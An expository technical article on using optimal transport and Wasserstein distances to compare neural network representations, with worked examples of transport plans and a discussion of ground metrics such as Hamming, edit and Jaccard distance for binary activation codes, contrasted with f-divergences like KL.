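# Optimal transport for comparing neural network representations, and the choice of ground metric

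## Representations, distributions and the transport problem

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that measures how far apart two collections are. It treats each collection as mass spread over its items, and defines the distance between the two as the lowest total cost of rearranging the mass of one into the mass of the other. The cost of moving one unit of mass between any two items is called the ground cost, or the ground metric when it behaves like a distance. Different ground costs can give very different distances between the same two collections.

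Researchers use optimal transport to compare the internal activity of neural networks. A network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, that each produce a number. Two networks can agree on every output and still differ in these intermediate numbers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns the intermediate numbers. Representational comparisons have helped researchers study how networks change during training and how extra width or depth affects them.

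### The table of responses

To compare two networks, a researcher chooses a set of inputs, runs both networks on them, and records what every unit in the chosen layer produces. This gives one table per network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The table is the network's representation at that layer. (Image networks often arrange a layer's activity in a grid, and flattening the grid turns it into an ordinary row.)

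Suppose network A has two units, network B has three, and both have processed the same three photographs.

| Input | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A table can be read by columns, as a set of units, or by rows, as a set of inputs. The column under A1, (0, 1, 3), lists that unit's response to each photograph. Neuroscientists call such a list a tuning curve. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives the classic example of cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular orientations. The row for the cat photograph is the point (0, 2) in network A and the point (0, 1, 2) in network B. With $M$ inputs and $N$ units, a table is either $N$ points in $M$-dimensional space or $M$ points in $N$-dimensional space.

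The two readings pose different problems. Every tuning curve here has three entries, so A1 and B2 sit in the same space and the distance between them is easy to compute. But the units aren't paired across networks. Their order within a layer is arbitrary, so nothing marks B1 as the counterpart of A1, and with two units in one layer and three in the other, no one-to-one pairing exists. Rows are already paired, since both networks received the same cat photograph, but (0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have different lengths, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Even between layers of equal width, the first coordinate in one network has no particular relation to the first coordinate in the other.

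Either set becomes a distribution once each item has a mass and the masses add up to 1. Khosla and Williams give each of $N$ neurons mass $1/N$, so A1 and A2 would each have mass 1/2 and the three units of B would each have mass 1/3. The arbitrary order of a table's columns doesn't affect this distribution, because the masses are assigned to tuning curves rather than column numbers.

Giving every unit equal mass is a natural convention. Under it, a unit that never responds gets the same weight as the most active unit in the layer, and each unit counts for less as the layer gets wider. Some collections already come with weights. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes documents as distributions over words, with each word's mass set by how often it occurs. A language model's prediction of the next word is already a distribution.

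### Kantorovich's problem

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in the eighteenth century, requiring all of an item's mass to go to a single destination. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass to split, which turned the problem into a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard algorithms solve reliably.

Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, explain Kantorovich's version with warehouses and factories. Warehouse $i$ holds $a_i$ units of a raw material, factory $j$ needs $b_j$ units, and a transport company charges $C_{ij}$ to carry one unit from $i$ to $j$. The operator has to decide how much to send along each route. Written out for $n$ sources and $k$ targets, the ingredients are:

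- the masses $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_k$, each set adding up to 1;
- the cost matrix $C$, with one entry for every source and target;
- the transport plan $P$, also known as a coupling, where $P_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from source $i$ to target $j$.

The problem is to find

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j .$$

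The constraints fix the plan's marginals (its row and column totals), so each source sends exactly what it holds and each target receives exactly what it needs.

The product plan $P_{ij}=a_i b_j$, which spreads every source over all the targets in proportion to their masses, always meets these constraints. It is seldom a good plan. Peyré shows that when all masses are positive, it is optimal only if every other plan is optimal too. Low-cost plans tend to be sparse, and some optimal plan always has at most $n+k-1$ nonzero entries. Between two layers of 1,000 units, that means at most 1,999 nonzero entries out of a million. When both sides have the same number of units and all masses are equal, as they would be for those layers, some optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, so splitting a unit's mass cannot lower the cost. The optimum need not be unique, so two solvers can return different plans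 with the same cost.

### Two items into three

Take only the cat row of the table above. Each unit is then a single number. Network A has two items, at positions 0 and 2, with mass 1/2 each, and network B has three items, at positions 0, 1 and 2, with mass 1/3 each. Let the cost be squared distance. The cheapest plan is this:

| | To 0 (needs 1/3) | To 1 (needs 1/3) | To 2 (needs 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
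| From 0 (holds 1/2) | cost 0, send 1/3 | cost 1, send 1/6 | cost 4, send 0 |
| From 2 (holds 1/2) | cost 4, send 0 | cost 1, send 1/6 | cost 0, send 1/3 |

Each source fills the target at its own position at zero cost and has mass 1/6 left over. Each source sends this remaining mass to the middle target, so both sources split their mass between two targets, and the total cost is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The product plan sends mass 1/6 along every route and costs 5/3.

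No plan costs less than 1/3, because the target at position 1 needs mass 1/3 and both sources lie at distance 1 from it. *Computational Optimal Transport* gives a general form of this check. Suppose a contractor charges $f_i$ per unit to collect from source $i$ and $g_j$ per unit to deliver to target $j$, with $f_i+g_j$ never above $C_{ij}$. The contractor's total bill, $\sum_i f_i a_i+\sum_j g_j b_j$, cannot exceed the cost of any plan, and the prices that maximize the bill make it equal to the minimum cost. In the example, the contractor charges 1 per unit to deliver to the middle target and nothing for anything else. The bill is therefore 1/3, which proves that the plan is optimal.

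We can also get the same answer by copying the items. If we make three copies of each source and two copies of each target, both sides have six items of mass 1/6. The sources are at 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and the targets are at 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. Matching the two sides in sorted order is optimal on a line when the cost is squared distance. Two of the six pairs are one step apart and the others coincide, so the cost is 2/6.

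### The Wasserstein distance

To turn the minimum cost into a distance between distributions, put all the items on one list. In the example the list is the positions 0, 1 and 2, network A is the distribution (1/2, 0, 1/2) and network B is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Let $D_{ij}$ be a distance between items $i$ and $j$, and let the cost be $D_{ij}$ raised to a power $p$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

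$$W_p(a,b)=\Big(\min_{P}\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^{\,p}\,P_{ij}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

In the example, mass 1/3 moves a distance of 1 and the rest stays put, so the minimum inside the brackets is 1/3 for every $p$, giving $W_1=1/3$ and $W_2=\sqrt{1/3}\approx 0.58$. The order $p$ matters more when parts of the mass move different distances. Moving a hundredth of the mass a distance of 10 adds 0.1 to the sum at $p=1$ and 1 at $p=2$. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) accordingly treats $p$ as a setting for sensitivity to outliers that the user chooses along with the underlying distance.

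*Computational Optimal Transport* credits the term "ground metric" for $D$ to a 2000 paper by Rubner and colleagues. For $p\ge 1$, $W_p$ is a true metric on distributions if $D$ is a true metric on items, which takes three conditions:

- $D$ is symmetric;
- $D$ is zero between an item and itself, and positive between any two different items;
- $D$ satisfies the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route.

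The triangle inequality for $W_p$ follows from chaining plans. An optimal plan from $a$ to $b$ and another from $b$ to $c$ combine into a valid plan from $a$ to $c$ if the mass arriving at each item of $b$ is sent on in the proportions that the second plan prescribes. By the triangle inequality for $D$, the distance from start to end of each combined route is at most the sum of the distances of its two legs. The optimal plan from $a$ to $c$ has a cost no greater than that of this combined plan.

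The root in the formula is needed to satisfy the triangle inequality. With squared distance and no root, moving a unit of mass from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2 has a cost of 1 for each move, but moving it directly from 0 to 2 has a cost of 4. Taking the root reduces the 4 to 2, which satisfies the inequality. (For orders between 0 and 1, the minimum cost without the root is the metric instead.) The second condition is needed because, if two distinct items are at distance zero, mass moves between them at zero cost, and two different distributions can then be at distance zero. Kantorovich's problem has a solution for any finite cost matrix, so a solver will return a number even when the chosen cost does not give a metric.

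### Items that are not vectors

Kantorovich's problem does not refer to coordinates, so the positions 0, 1 and 2 entered the example only through the six costs in the table. Using all three photographs instead of just the cat photograph changes only those costs. The squared distances from A1 to the three units of B become 0, 2 and 14, and those from A2 become 14, 6 and 0. The same plan remains optimal, and its cost rises to 4/3.

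The items can be anything with defined pairwise costs. *The Quantum Wasserstein Distance of Order 1* (De Palma, Marvian and colleagues, 2020) defines the classical Wasserstein distance for any finite set with any distance on it. Its example for strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. When no structure is available, a researcher can use the trivial distance, which is 0 between an item and itself and 1 between any two different items.

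Differences between items that the cost matrix leaves out have no effect on the result, and two different pairs of networks get the same distance if their costs and masses coincide. Averaging two cost matrices is not a neutral way to settle a choice between them. Peyré proves that the transport cost is concave in the cost matrix, so the transport cost under the average of two matrices is at least the average of their separate transport costs. This is because the same plan must be used for both matrices.

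### Divergences and two relaxed problems

Many comparisons of distributions use no cost matrix at all. For two lists of probabilities $a$ and $b$ over the same items, the three that come up most often alongside transport are:

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_i a_i\log(a_i/b_i)$, which is infinite if $b$ gives zero probability to an item that $a$ considers possible.
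- The Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from $a$ and from $b$ to their midpoint $(a+b)/2$, which never exceeds $\log 2$.
- Total variation, $\tfrac12\sum_i|a_i-b_i|$, which runs from 0 to 1. (Some authors, Peyré among them, leave out the factor of one half.)

The KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation are all f-divergences, so they depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities at each item. For (1/2, 0, 1/2) against (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the KL divergence is $\log 1.5\approx 0.41$ in one direction and infinite in the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.13, and total variation is 1/3. De Palma and colleagues note that total variation also equals $W_1$ under the trivial distance.

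KL divergence also appears in entropic regularization, which researchers often use instead of solving the exact transport problem. It adds to the transport cost a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the KL divergence of the plan from the product plan, which discourages concentrated plans. The optimum is then unique, and with positive masses every route carries some mass. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds it by repeated rescaling. It starts from a table with entries $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, scales the rows to their correct totals, then scales the columns, which disturbs the row totals, and repeats until both sets of totals are correct. The regularized version of the two-to-three example can be solved exactly. The middle target still receives 1/6 from each side, but each outer target now gets a share $1/(1+e^{4/\varepsilon})$ of its mass from the far source. At $\varepsilon=1$ that share is 1.8%, and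 the transport cost rises from 0.333 to 0.381. At $\varepsilon=4$ the share is 27% and the cost is 1.05. As $\varepsilon$ grows further, the cost approaches the product plan's 5/3. The effect of a given $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on how large the costs are.

Unbalanced transport penalizes deviations from the prescribed marginals instead of forbidding them, so some mass can stay unmatched. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses a one-sided version to find which parts of a network correspond to the variables of a hypothesized algorithm. It fixes the marginal on the algorithm's side and relaxes the one on the network's side, so that irrelevant parts of the network need not receive any mass. In the two-to-three example, suppose we fix network A's masses, omit the entropic term, and add a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence of B's received masses from the prescribed thirds.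 At $\beta=1$ the middle item, B2, receives about 0.16 instead of 0.33. Its share returns to a third as $\beta$ grows, and both its share and the total cost fall to zero as $\beta$ does. Leaving items unmatched is useful in a search for counterparts, where most candidates are irrelevant. It would be a defect in a measure of how much two whole networks differ, because B2, the only unit of B with no exact counterpart in A, would no longer count.

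## Hamming distance and other ground metrics for discrete objects

Strings, binary codes and rankings come without coordinates, so anyone who wants to transport mass between them has to decide directly what each pair of items costs. Five metrics cover most of the cases that come up for neural networks. Two have already appeared: the trivial distance, also known as the 0/1 metric, and Hamming distance, which counts the differing positions in two strings of equal length. The other three are:

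- Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turn one string into the other. The strings can have different lengths. (Many versions also allow substitutions.)
- Jaccard distance compares two binary codes by their ones alone. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of positions where the codes have a 1, it is $1-|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$.
- Kendall's tau distance is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders.

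The three metrics on strings can disagree sharply:

| Pair of strings | 0/1 | Hamming | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 and 00000001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00000000 and 11111111 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 01010101 and 10101010 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The 0/1 metric assigns all three pairs the same distance. Hamming distance separates one changed bit from eight, but it gives the shifted pattern in the last row the same value as a pattern with every bit flipped. Edit distance is small for the shifted pattern because it takes only two edits, deleting the leading 0 and adding a 0 at the end. Similarly, the ranking ABCD differs from both BCDA and DCBA in every position, but its Kendall's tau distance is 3 to BCDA, where only the pairs containing A have changed order, and 6 to DCBA, where every pair has.

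Some authors, including Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024) in *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*, use the name "Hamming" for the 0/1 metric, which agrees with Hamming distance only on strings of length one. Dividing edit distance by the combined length of the strings scales it to between 0 and 1, but, as *Non-Classifiability of Kolmogorov Diffeomorphisms up to Isomorphism* (2023) notes, the result violates the triangle inequality when lengths vary. For example, the strings 0 and 1 are each at distance 1/3 from 01, but at distance 1 from each other.

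### From strings to distributions over strings

Transport under the 0/1 metric gives total variation. At each item $x$, at most $\min(a_x,b_x)$ of the mass can stay in place, and the rest moves a distance of exactly 1 wherever it goes. The transport distance is therefore $1-\sum_x\min(a_x,b_x)$, which equals $\tfrac12\sum_x|a_x-b_x|$.

With Hamming distance as the ground metric, the minimum cost is Ornstein's d-bar distance. Climenhaga and Kumari (2026), in *Effective uniqueness of the measure of maximal entropy in Ornstein's $\bar{d}$-metric*, trace it to Donald Ornstein's proof that Bernoulli shifts (infinite sequences of independent draws from a fixed distribution) are equivalent whenever they have the same entropy. They divide the number of differing positions by the length $n$, whereas De Palma and colleagues use the plain count. We write $W_H$ for the minimum cost with the plain count.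 *Feldman-Katok pseudometric and the GIKN construction of nonhyperbolic ergodic measures* (2017) describes Feldman's f-bar distance, which is the same construction with edit distance in place of Hamming distance.

*Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources* (2010) explains the d-bar distance for long random sequences as the fraction of a typical sequence from one process that must change for it to look typical of the other. For example, the d-bar distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1, because changing a tenth of the fair coin's tosses from tails to heads is enough. Over 1,000 tosses, $W_H$ is 100. Total variation over the same tosses is already above 0.99, because the number of heads almost always shows which coin was tossed, so it can barely increase if the bias grows.

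### Three distributions on four bits

A 4-bit code can record which of four neurons are active. If a distribution P puts half its mass on 0000 and half on 1111, all four neurons are active or inactive together. If Q puts half on 0001 and half on 1110, the fourth neuron is active exactly when the other three are inactive. If R puts half on 0011 and half on 1100, the neurons form two pairs, and exactly one pair is active at a time.

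P shares no code with Q or R, so its total variation from each is 1, the maximum. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ in both. The Hamming distances are these:

| | 0001 (Q) | 1110 (Q) | 0011 (R) | 1100 (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 (P) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1111 (P) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The optimal plan from P to Q sends 0000 to 0001 and 1111 to 1110, moving mass an average Hamming distance of 1. Every plan from P to R moves mass an average distance of 2. Under Hamming transport, Q is therefore closer to P than R is, a difference that total variation does not capture. The transport distance from Q to R is 1, so Q lies exactly halfway between P and R.

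Comparing P, Q and R one bit at a time, without transport, finds no difference, because every bit is on half the time under all three. Climenhaga and Kumari prove a lemma that explains when bit-by-bit comparison works. Any plan between two distributions over strings also moves mass at each position $j$, and the amount it moves there is at least the total variation $\mathrm{TV}_j$ between the two distributions of that position's symbol. Adding up the positions gives $\sum_j \mathrm{TV}_j\le W_H$. When the positions are independent within each distribution, the best plans for the single positions combine into one plan for whole strings, and the two sides are equal. The coin tosses meet that condition. P, Q and R differ only in how their bits depend on one another, so the lower bound is 0 while the true distances are 1 and 2.

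### Bounds by total variation

Total variation still limits how large or small Hamming transport can be. Two different strings of length $n$ differ in at least one position and at most $n$, so for every pair

$$\mathbf 1[x\ne y]\ \le\ h(x,y)\ \le\ n\,\mathbf 1[x\ne y],$$

where $h$ is Hamming distance and $\mathbf 1[x\ne y]$ is the 0/1 metric. Averaging over any transport plan preserves both inequalities, and so does minimizing over plans. The result is

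$$\mathrm{TV}(a,b)\ \le\ W_H(a,b)\ \le\ n\,\mathrm{TV}(a,b).$$

P and Q attain the lower bound because they become identical when the fourth bit is dropped. De Palma and colleagues show that the two distances are equal whenever dropping a single position makes the distributions identical. A distribution concentrated on 0000 and one concentrated on 1111 attain the upper bound, with a total variation of 1 and a Hamming cost of 4.

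The gap between the bounds grows with $n$, so for long strings total variation says little about $W_H$ unless it is very small. An inequality due to Marton, which both Climenhaga and Kumari and De Palma and colleagues build on, does better when the positions of $b$ are independent. In that case

$$W_H(a,b)\le\sqrt{\tfrac n2\,\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)}.$$

For the 1,000 tosses, when $b$ is the fair coin, the divergence is about 20.1 and the inequality gives a bound of 100.3, while the true value is 100. The inequality cannot be used for P, Q and R, because their bits are dependent and the divergences are infinite.

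### Do these metrics go beyond vector distances?

Hamming distance is the usual example of a ground cost that goes beyond distances between vectors, and for binary codes it is a poor one. Two bits differ by 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither number, so

$$h(u,v)=\sum_i|u_i-v_i|=\sum_i(u_i-v_i)^2 .$$

For binary codes of 0s and 1s, Hamming distance equals both the $L_1$ distance (the sum of absolute differences) and the squared Euclidean distance. $W_1$ under Hamming distance therefore equals $W_2^2$ under Euclidean distance. If the codes use $-1$ and $+1$ instead, the inner product of two codes equals their length minus twice their Hamming distance, so it carries the same information.

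Most of the other metrics reduce to vectors as well. For strings over a larger alphabet, give each position one coordinate per symbol, with a 1 for the symbol that occurs there. A differing position then changes two coordinates, and the squared Euclidean distance is twice the Hamming distance. The 0/1 metric is the special case where the whole string counts as one symbol. Kendall's tau is the Hamming distance between codes with one bit per pair of items, where the bit records which of the two ranks higher. (Three items give three bits and eight codes, of which only six are rankings. The other two put A above B, B above C and C above A, or the reverse.)

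Jaccard distance is also a squared Euclidean distance between suitable, very long vectors, because it is an average of 0/1 metrics. Each shuffle of the positions gives one such metric, which is 0 if two codes have their first 1 at the same position and 1 otherwise. Under a random shuffle, the first positions match with probability $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of positions at which the two codes have a 1, so averaging the metrics over all shuffles gives the Jaccard distance.

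Edit distance, unlike Hamming distance, cannot always be written as squared Euclidean distance between vectors. Suppose an edit is an insertion or a deletion, and consider the strings 0, 1 and 010 in one group and 01 and 10 in another. Each string is one edit from every string in the other group and two edits from every other string in its own. If these were squared Euclidean distances, the squared distance between the centres of the two groups would be the average distance across groups minus a correction for the spread within each group. This comes to $1-\tfrac69-\tfrac24=-\tfrac16$, which is impossible because a squared distance cannot be negative. These edit distances cannot be ordinary Euclidean or $L_1$ distances either, since both can always be rewritten as squared Euclidean distances between some other set of points.

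Even edit distance can be written as a distance between vectors, as can any metric $D$ on a finite set. If each item is represented by its row of the distance matrix, the distance between two items is the largest coordinate difference between their rows. This holds because the triangle inequality gives $|D_{ik}-D_{jk}| \le D_{ij}$ for every $k$, with equality at $k=j$. Only a ground cost that isn't a metric, such as an asymmetric one, can avoid this representation. It is more useful to ask whether a ground metric uses the network's own activation vectors or some other description of the items. Hamming distance between on/off codes uses a different description, because the codes discard how strongly each unit responds.

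### Where binary codes arise in networks

The most common source of binary codes is the ReLU unit, which outputs a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. For a given input, writing 1 for each active unit in a layer and 0 for each inactive one gives a binary code called the activation pattern. *The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to smoother units such as GELU by recording whether each output is positive. Binary codes also arise in feature selection, as masks that show which features a method keeps.

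Autoencoders offer a third route. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a larger network's activity as a sum of a few components, or latents, each with its own strength. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each token (32 in many of its runs) and sets their strengths to 1. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) passes a language model's hidden state through a step function that outputs 0 or 1. By default, it uses four times as many bits as the hidden state has dimensions. Its training objective penalizes reconstruction error, the entropy of the bits across a batch, and correlations between bits.

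Hamming distance can compare only strings whose positions correspond. Suppose we replace each positive number in the earlier table of responses to three photographs with 1 and every other number with 0. Each column then represents a unit. A1 is 011, A2 is 110, and the units of network B are 011, 111 and 110. The positions correspond because both networks were given the same photographs, and the distances to B's units are 0, 1 and 2 from A1, and 2, 1 and 0 from A2. With equal masses on the units of each network, the transport cost is 1/3. Hamming distance does not apply to the rows, which represent photographs, because the cat photograph is 01 in A and 011 in B. Since units have no fixed counterparts across networks, Hamming distance can compare the activation patterns of inputs only within one network, or between copies whose units still match.

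### What the distance between activation patterns measures

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in input space. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, point out that the Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of these boundaries that the straight line between the two inputs crosses. If the distance is zero, both inputs lie in a region where the network is a single linear function. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, penalized a smooth version of the Hamming distance between patterns at opposite corners of a small box around each training image to make image classifiers more stable.

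In a deep network, the boundaries of later units bend, so a straight line can cross the same boundary twice. Lewandowski and colleagues call this folding and measure it along the line between two inputs. Suppose the activation patterns along this line are 000, 111 and 001. The path changes 3 + 2 = 5 bits in total but never gets further than Hamming distance 3 from its start, so the folding measure is $1-3/5=0.4$. The last input is further from the start than the middle one in input space, but closer in Hamming distance.

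Hamming distance is exactly the right ground metric in one setting. Chaudhari and Moura freeze the weights of a one-hidden-layer network at random values and train only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. They prove that an input then influences training only through its activation pattern. The squared distance between two inputs' gradients is proportional to the Hamming distance between their patterns, as is an upper bound on how fast their predictions can diverge. Inputs with the same pattern receive the same updates, however far apart they are. When the weights are also trained, their gradients depend on the inputs themselves as well, and the proportionality no longer holds.

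The same paper shows that, at random initialization, the expected share of differing bits is the angle between the two inputs divided by $\pi$, once each input has an extra constant coordinate to stand for the bias. Inputs 60 degrees apart therefore differ in a third of their bits on average. These random codes carry information, but only about geometry already present in the inputs. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that an untrained network gave almost every handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset its own pattern, but simple classifiers working from the patterns did poorly. Accuracy rose with training, and for five trained convolutional networks, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the patterns reached 98.6% to 99.5%. Unfamiliar inputs shared patterns far more often, with random noise producing fewer than a fifth as many distinct patterns as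 inputs.

### Evidence that learned codes carry meaning

The strongest evidence comes from *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They reduced the last hidden layer of each trained image classifier to the signs of its units, then labelled each test image by a vote among the training images nearest in Hamming distance. Across 540 models of three architectures, all large for their tasks, this vote was nearly as accurate as the full network. The accuracy gap was substantial in shallow or narrow networks, and fell below 3 percentage points only when both depth and width were large enough.

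Göring and colleagues also flipped a random 20% of the signs in every layer, which brought accuracy down to chance. Replacing every magnitude with random noise left residual networks at 93% to 95%, although feedforward networks with ReLU, GELU or SiLU units lost 32 to 36 points. The design of this comparison favours signs, because the noise experiment restored the original signs at every layer, while the damage from flipped signs could spread. A third experiment is more informative about Hamming distance as a ground metric. It added a training penalty that pushed the codes of same-class images apart. With SiLU units, training accuracy still reached 97%, but test accuracy fell to about 40%. The penalty may have had other effects too, but the result fits the view that closeness between codes matters for generalization. All of these results are for classifiers on small image datasets, and the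 paper leaves language models to future work.

*TopoGR* (Zheng, Tong et al., 2026) directly compares learned and random binary codes for product recommendation. Each product gets a code made of several 8-bit tokens, trained so that every bit adds or subtracts a fixed vector when a decoder reconstructs the product's description. Products whose codes differ in only a few bits therefore share most of these signed vectors. Random binary codes in the same system did consistently worse, so the benefit of the learned codes does not come from the binary format itself.

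Zheng and colleagues then compared cases where the correct next product's code was Hamming-close to the customer's history with cases where it was far, holding fixed the number of whole tokens the product shared with that history. A standard measure of ranking quality was between 2 and 6.2 times as high in the close cases, and about three times as high when there were no shared tokens. The system uses Hamming distance in training and ranking, so some of this gap is probably because the model has learned to favour close codes.

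The construction suggests a test of Hamming distance for binary autoencoders. Flipping one bit changes the reconstructed hidden state by that bit's decoder direction. If all decoder directions had the same length and were at right angles, the squared distance between two reconstructions would be proportional to the Hamming distance between their codes. With four times as many bits as dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so the two distances are at best approximately proportional, and how good the approximation is depends on which bits tend to differ together.

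### Three failures and their repairs

Hamming distance counts every bit equally, whether or not the bit matters, but frequent bits affect the average distance more than rare ones. A bit that is on with probability $p$ differs between two independently chosen inputs with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.002 at $p=0.001$, so one bit that is on half the time contributes as much to the average distance as about 250 bits that are each on for one input in a thousand. This matters in practice because Quirke and colleagues found that making latents binary increased the number of very frequent ones, which tended to be hard to interpret. The most frequent latent in one binary model fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas none in its continuous counterpart fired on more than a tenth.

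To avoid treating all bits equally, we can give each bit a weight and add up the weights of the bits that differ. The choice of weights is a judgement about which bits matter. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) weights each bit by the number of training images in a class that activate it, which favours bits typical of the class. If a code has uninterpretable latents that are nearly always active, this rule would make the distance worse by giving them large weights. Weights of $1/(2p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that a bit is active, would be a safer start because they equalize the bits' average contributions. Two codes that differ only in bits with zero weight have distance zero.

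Sparse codes raise a different problem, because most of their positions are zero in both codes. Two codes with 32 ones each out of 16,384 positions agree on 99.6% of positions even if they have no active latent in common. The raw count misleads as well when activity levels vary. Two codes with a single 1 each, in different places, are at Hamming distance 2, while two codes that have 32 ones each and share 30 of them are at distance 4. Hamming distance therefore puts the unrelated pair closer together. Jaccard distance ignores shared zeros and gives 1 for the unrelated pair and 0.12 for the similar one. (It needs a convention for two codes with no ones at all, usually a distance of zero.)

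If every code has exactly 32 ones, Hamming and Jaccard distance rank all pairs in the same order, since both depend only on the number of shared ones. They can still lead to different transport plans. Suppose one plan matches two pairs of codes that share 16 ones each, and another matches one identical pair and one pair with no ones in common. The total Hamming distance is 64 for both plans. The total Jaccard distance is 1.33 for the first plan and 1 for the second, so the second plan is better under Jaccard distance even though it includes a complete mismatch.

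Hamming distance also handles shifted strings poorly. One extra symbol at the start of a sequence moves every later symbol by one place, which can create a mismatch at every position. Edit distance fixes this but is slower to compute, since the standard method takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths. It is suitable only where the order of positions matters, as it does in a sentence or a sequence of actions but not among the units of a layer. Reordering the units in the same way for every input leaves Hamming and Jaccard distances between activation patterns unchanged, but it can change the edit distances.

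## What transport responds to and what divergences respond to

Choosing a ground metric takes work, and f-divergences such as KL divergence do without one. The argument that the work is worthwhile has four premises:

1. Relabelling the items one-to-one leaves every f-divergence unchanged.
2. A relabelling leaves all transport distances unchanged only if it is an isometry, which preserves the ground distance between every pair of items.
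3. How near the items are to one another matters for the comparison.
4. The chosen ground metric captures that nearness.

If all four hold, transport keeps important information that a divergence discards. The statements about relabelling are theorems, but those about nearness are judgements that a researcher has to make again for each comparison.

### Relabelling and isometry

An f-divergence is a sum with one term per item, and each term depends only on that item's two probabilities. Relabelling the items reorders the terms, so the total stays the same. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) proves this for general spaces, where the sum becomes an integral. Transport distances also stay the same if the relabelling is an isometry, meaning that it preserves the ground distance between every pair of items, because each transport plan then keeps its cost. Any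 other relabelling changes the ground distance between at least one pair of items. This changes the transport distance between two distributions that are each concentrated on one item of the pair, because that transport distance equals the ground distance between the items.

Swapping 0001 with 0011 and 1110 with 1100, while leaving the other twelve 4-bit codes alone, fixes the earlier distribution P and turns Q into R. Every f-divergence from P is therefore the same for Q and R, but the Hamming transport distance from P rises from 1 to 2. f-divergences stay the same under all of the roughly 21 trillion ways to relabel the sixteen codes. Hamming transport, as De Palma and colleagues note, stays the same when the positions are reordered or the symbols at one position are relabelled. On four bits, these operations generate all 384 isometries of the Hamming distance.

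Whether the distance between items should matter depends on what the items are. *Information Geometry Connecting Wasserstein Distance and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Amari, Karakida and Oizumi, 2017) gives the example of a picture treated as a distribution over its pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and shuffling the pixels destroys that structure, so a measure unaffected by shuffling is poorly suited to pictures. Such a measure is useful when the labels are arbitrary, as with serial numbers in a catalogue. Using the gap between two serial numbers as a ground cost would make the result depend on how someone happened to number the items.

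### What divergences offer in exchange

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to both distributions never increases an f-divergence. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) shows that the divergence stays the same if the ratio of the two probabilities can still be computed from the function's output. For the earlier fair and biased coins, the number of heads in 1,000 tosses is enough to compute that ratio, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of head counts is 20.1, the same as between the distributions of full sequences.

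In a layered network, the inequality means that if two distributions of hidden states pass through the same remaining layers, the divergence between them at the output is at most the divergence at the start. Transport has no such guarantee, because a later layer can stretch small distances into large ones. We can only say that if a layer multiplies distances by at most $L$, it multiplies $W_1$ by at most $L$.

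No measure can both obey the data-processing inequality and take nearness into account. The inequality implies that relabelling points can't increase the measure. A one-to-one relabelling can be undone, and undoing it can't increase the measure either, so the measure must stay the same. This holds even when the relabelling changes which points are near each other.

KL divergence also has a natural unit. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to record one distribution's outcomes with a code designed for another. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a code designed for a fair coin uses 1,000 bits and the best code needs about 971 on average. The difference of 29 bits is the KL divergence summed over the tosses. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, point out that KL divergence adds up over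 independent parts, which fits this reading. Transport distances are in the units of the ground metric. Hamming distance counts changed bits, which is equally easy to interpret, but many ground metrics on activation vectors have no such meaning.

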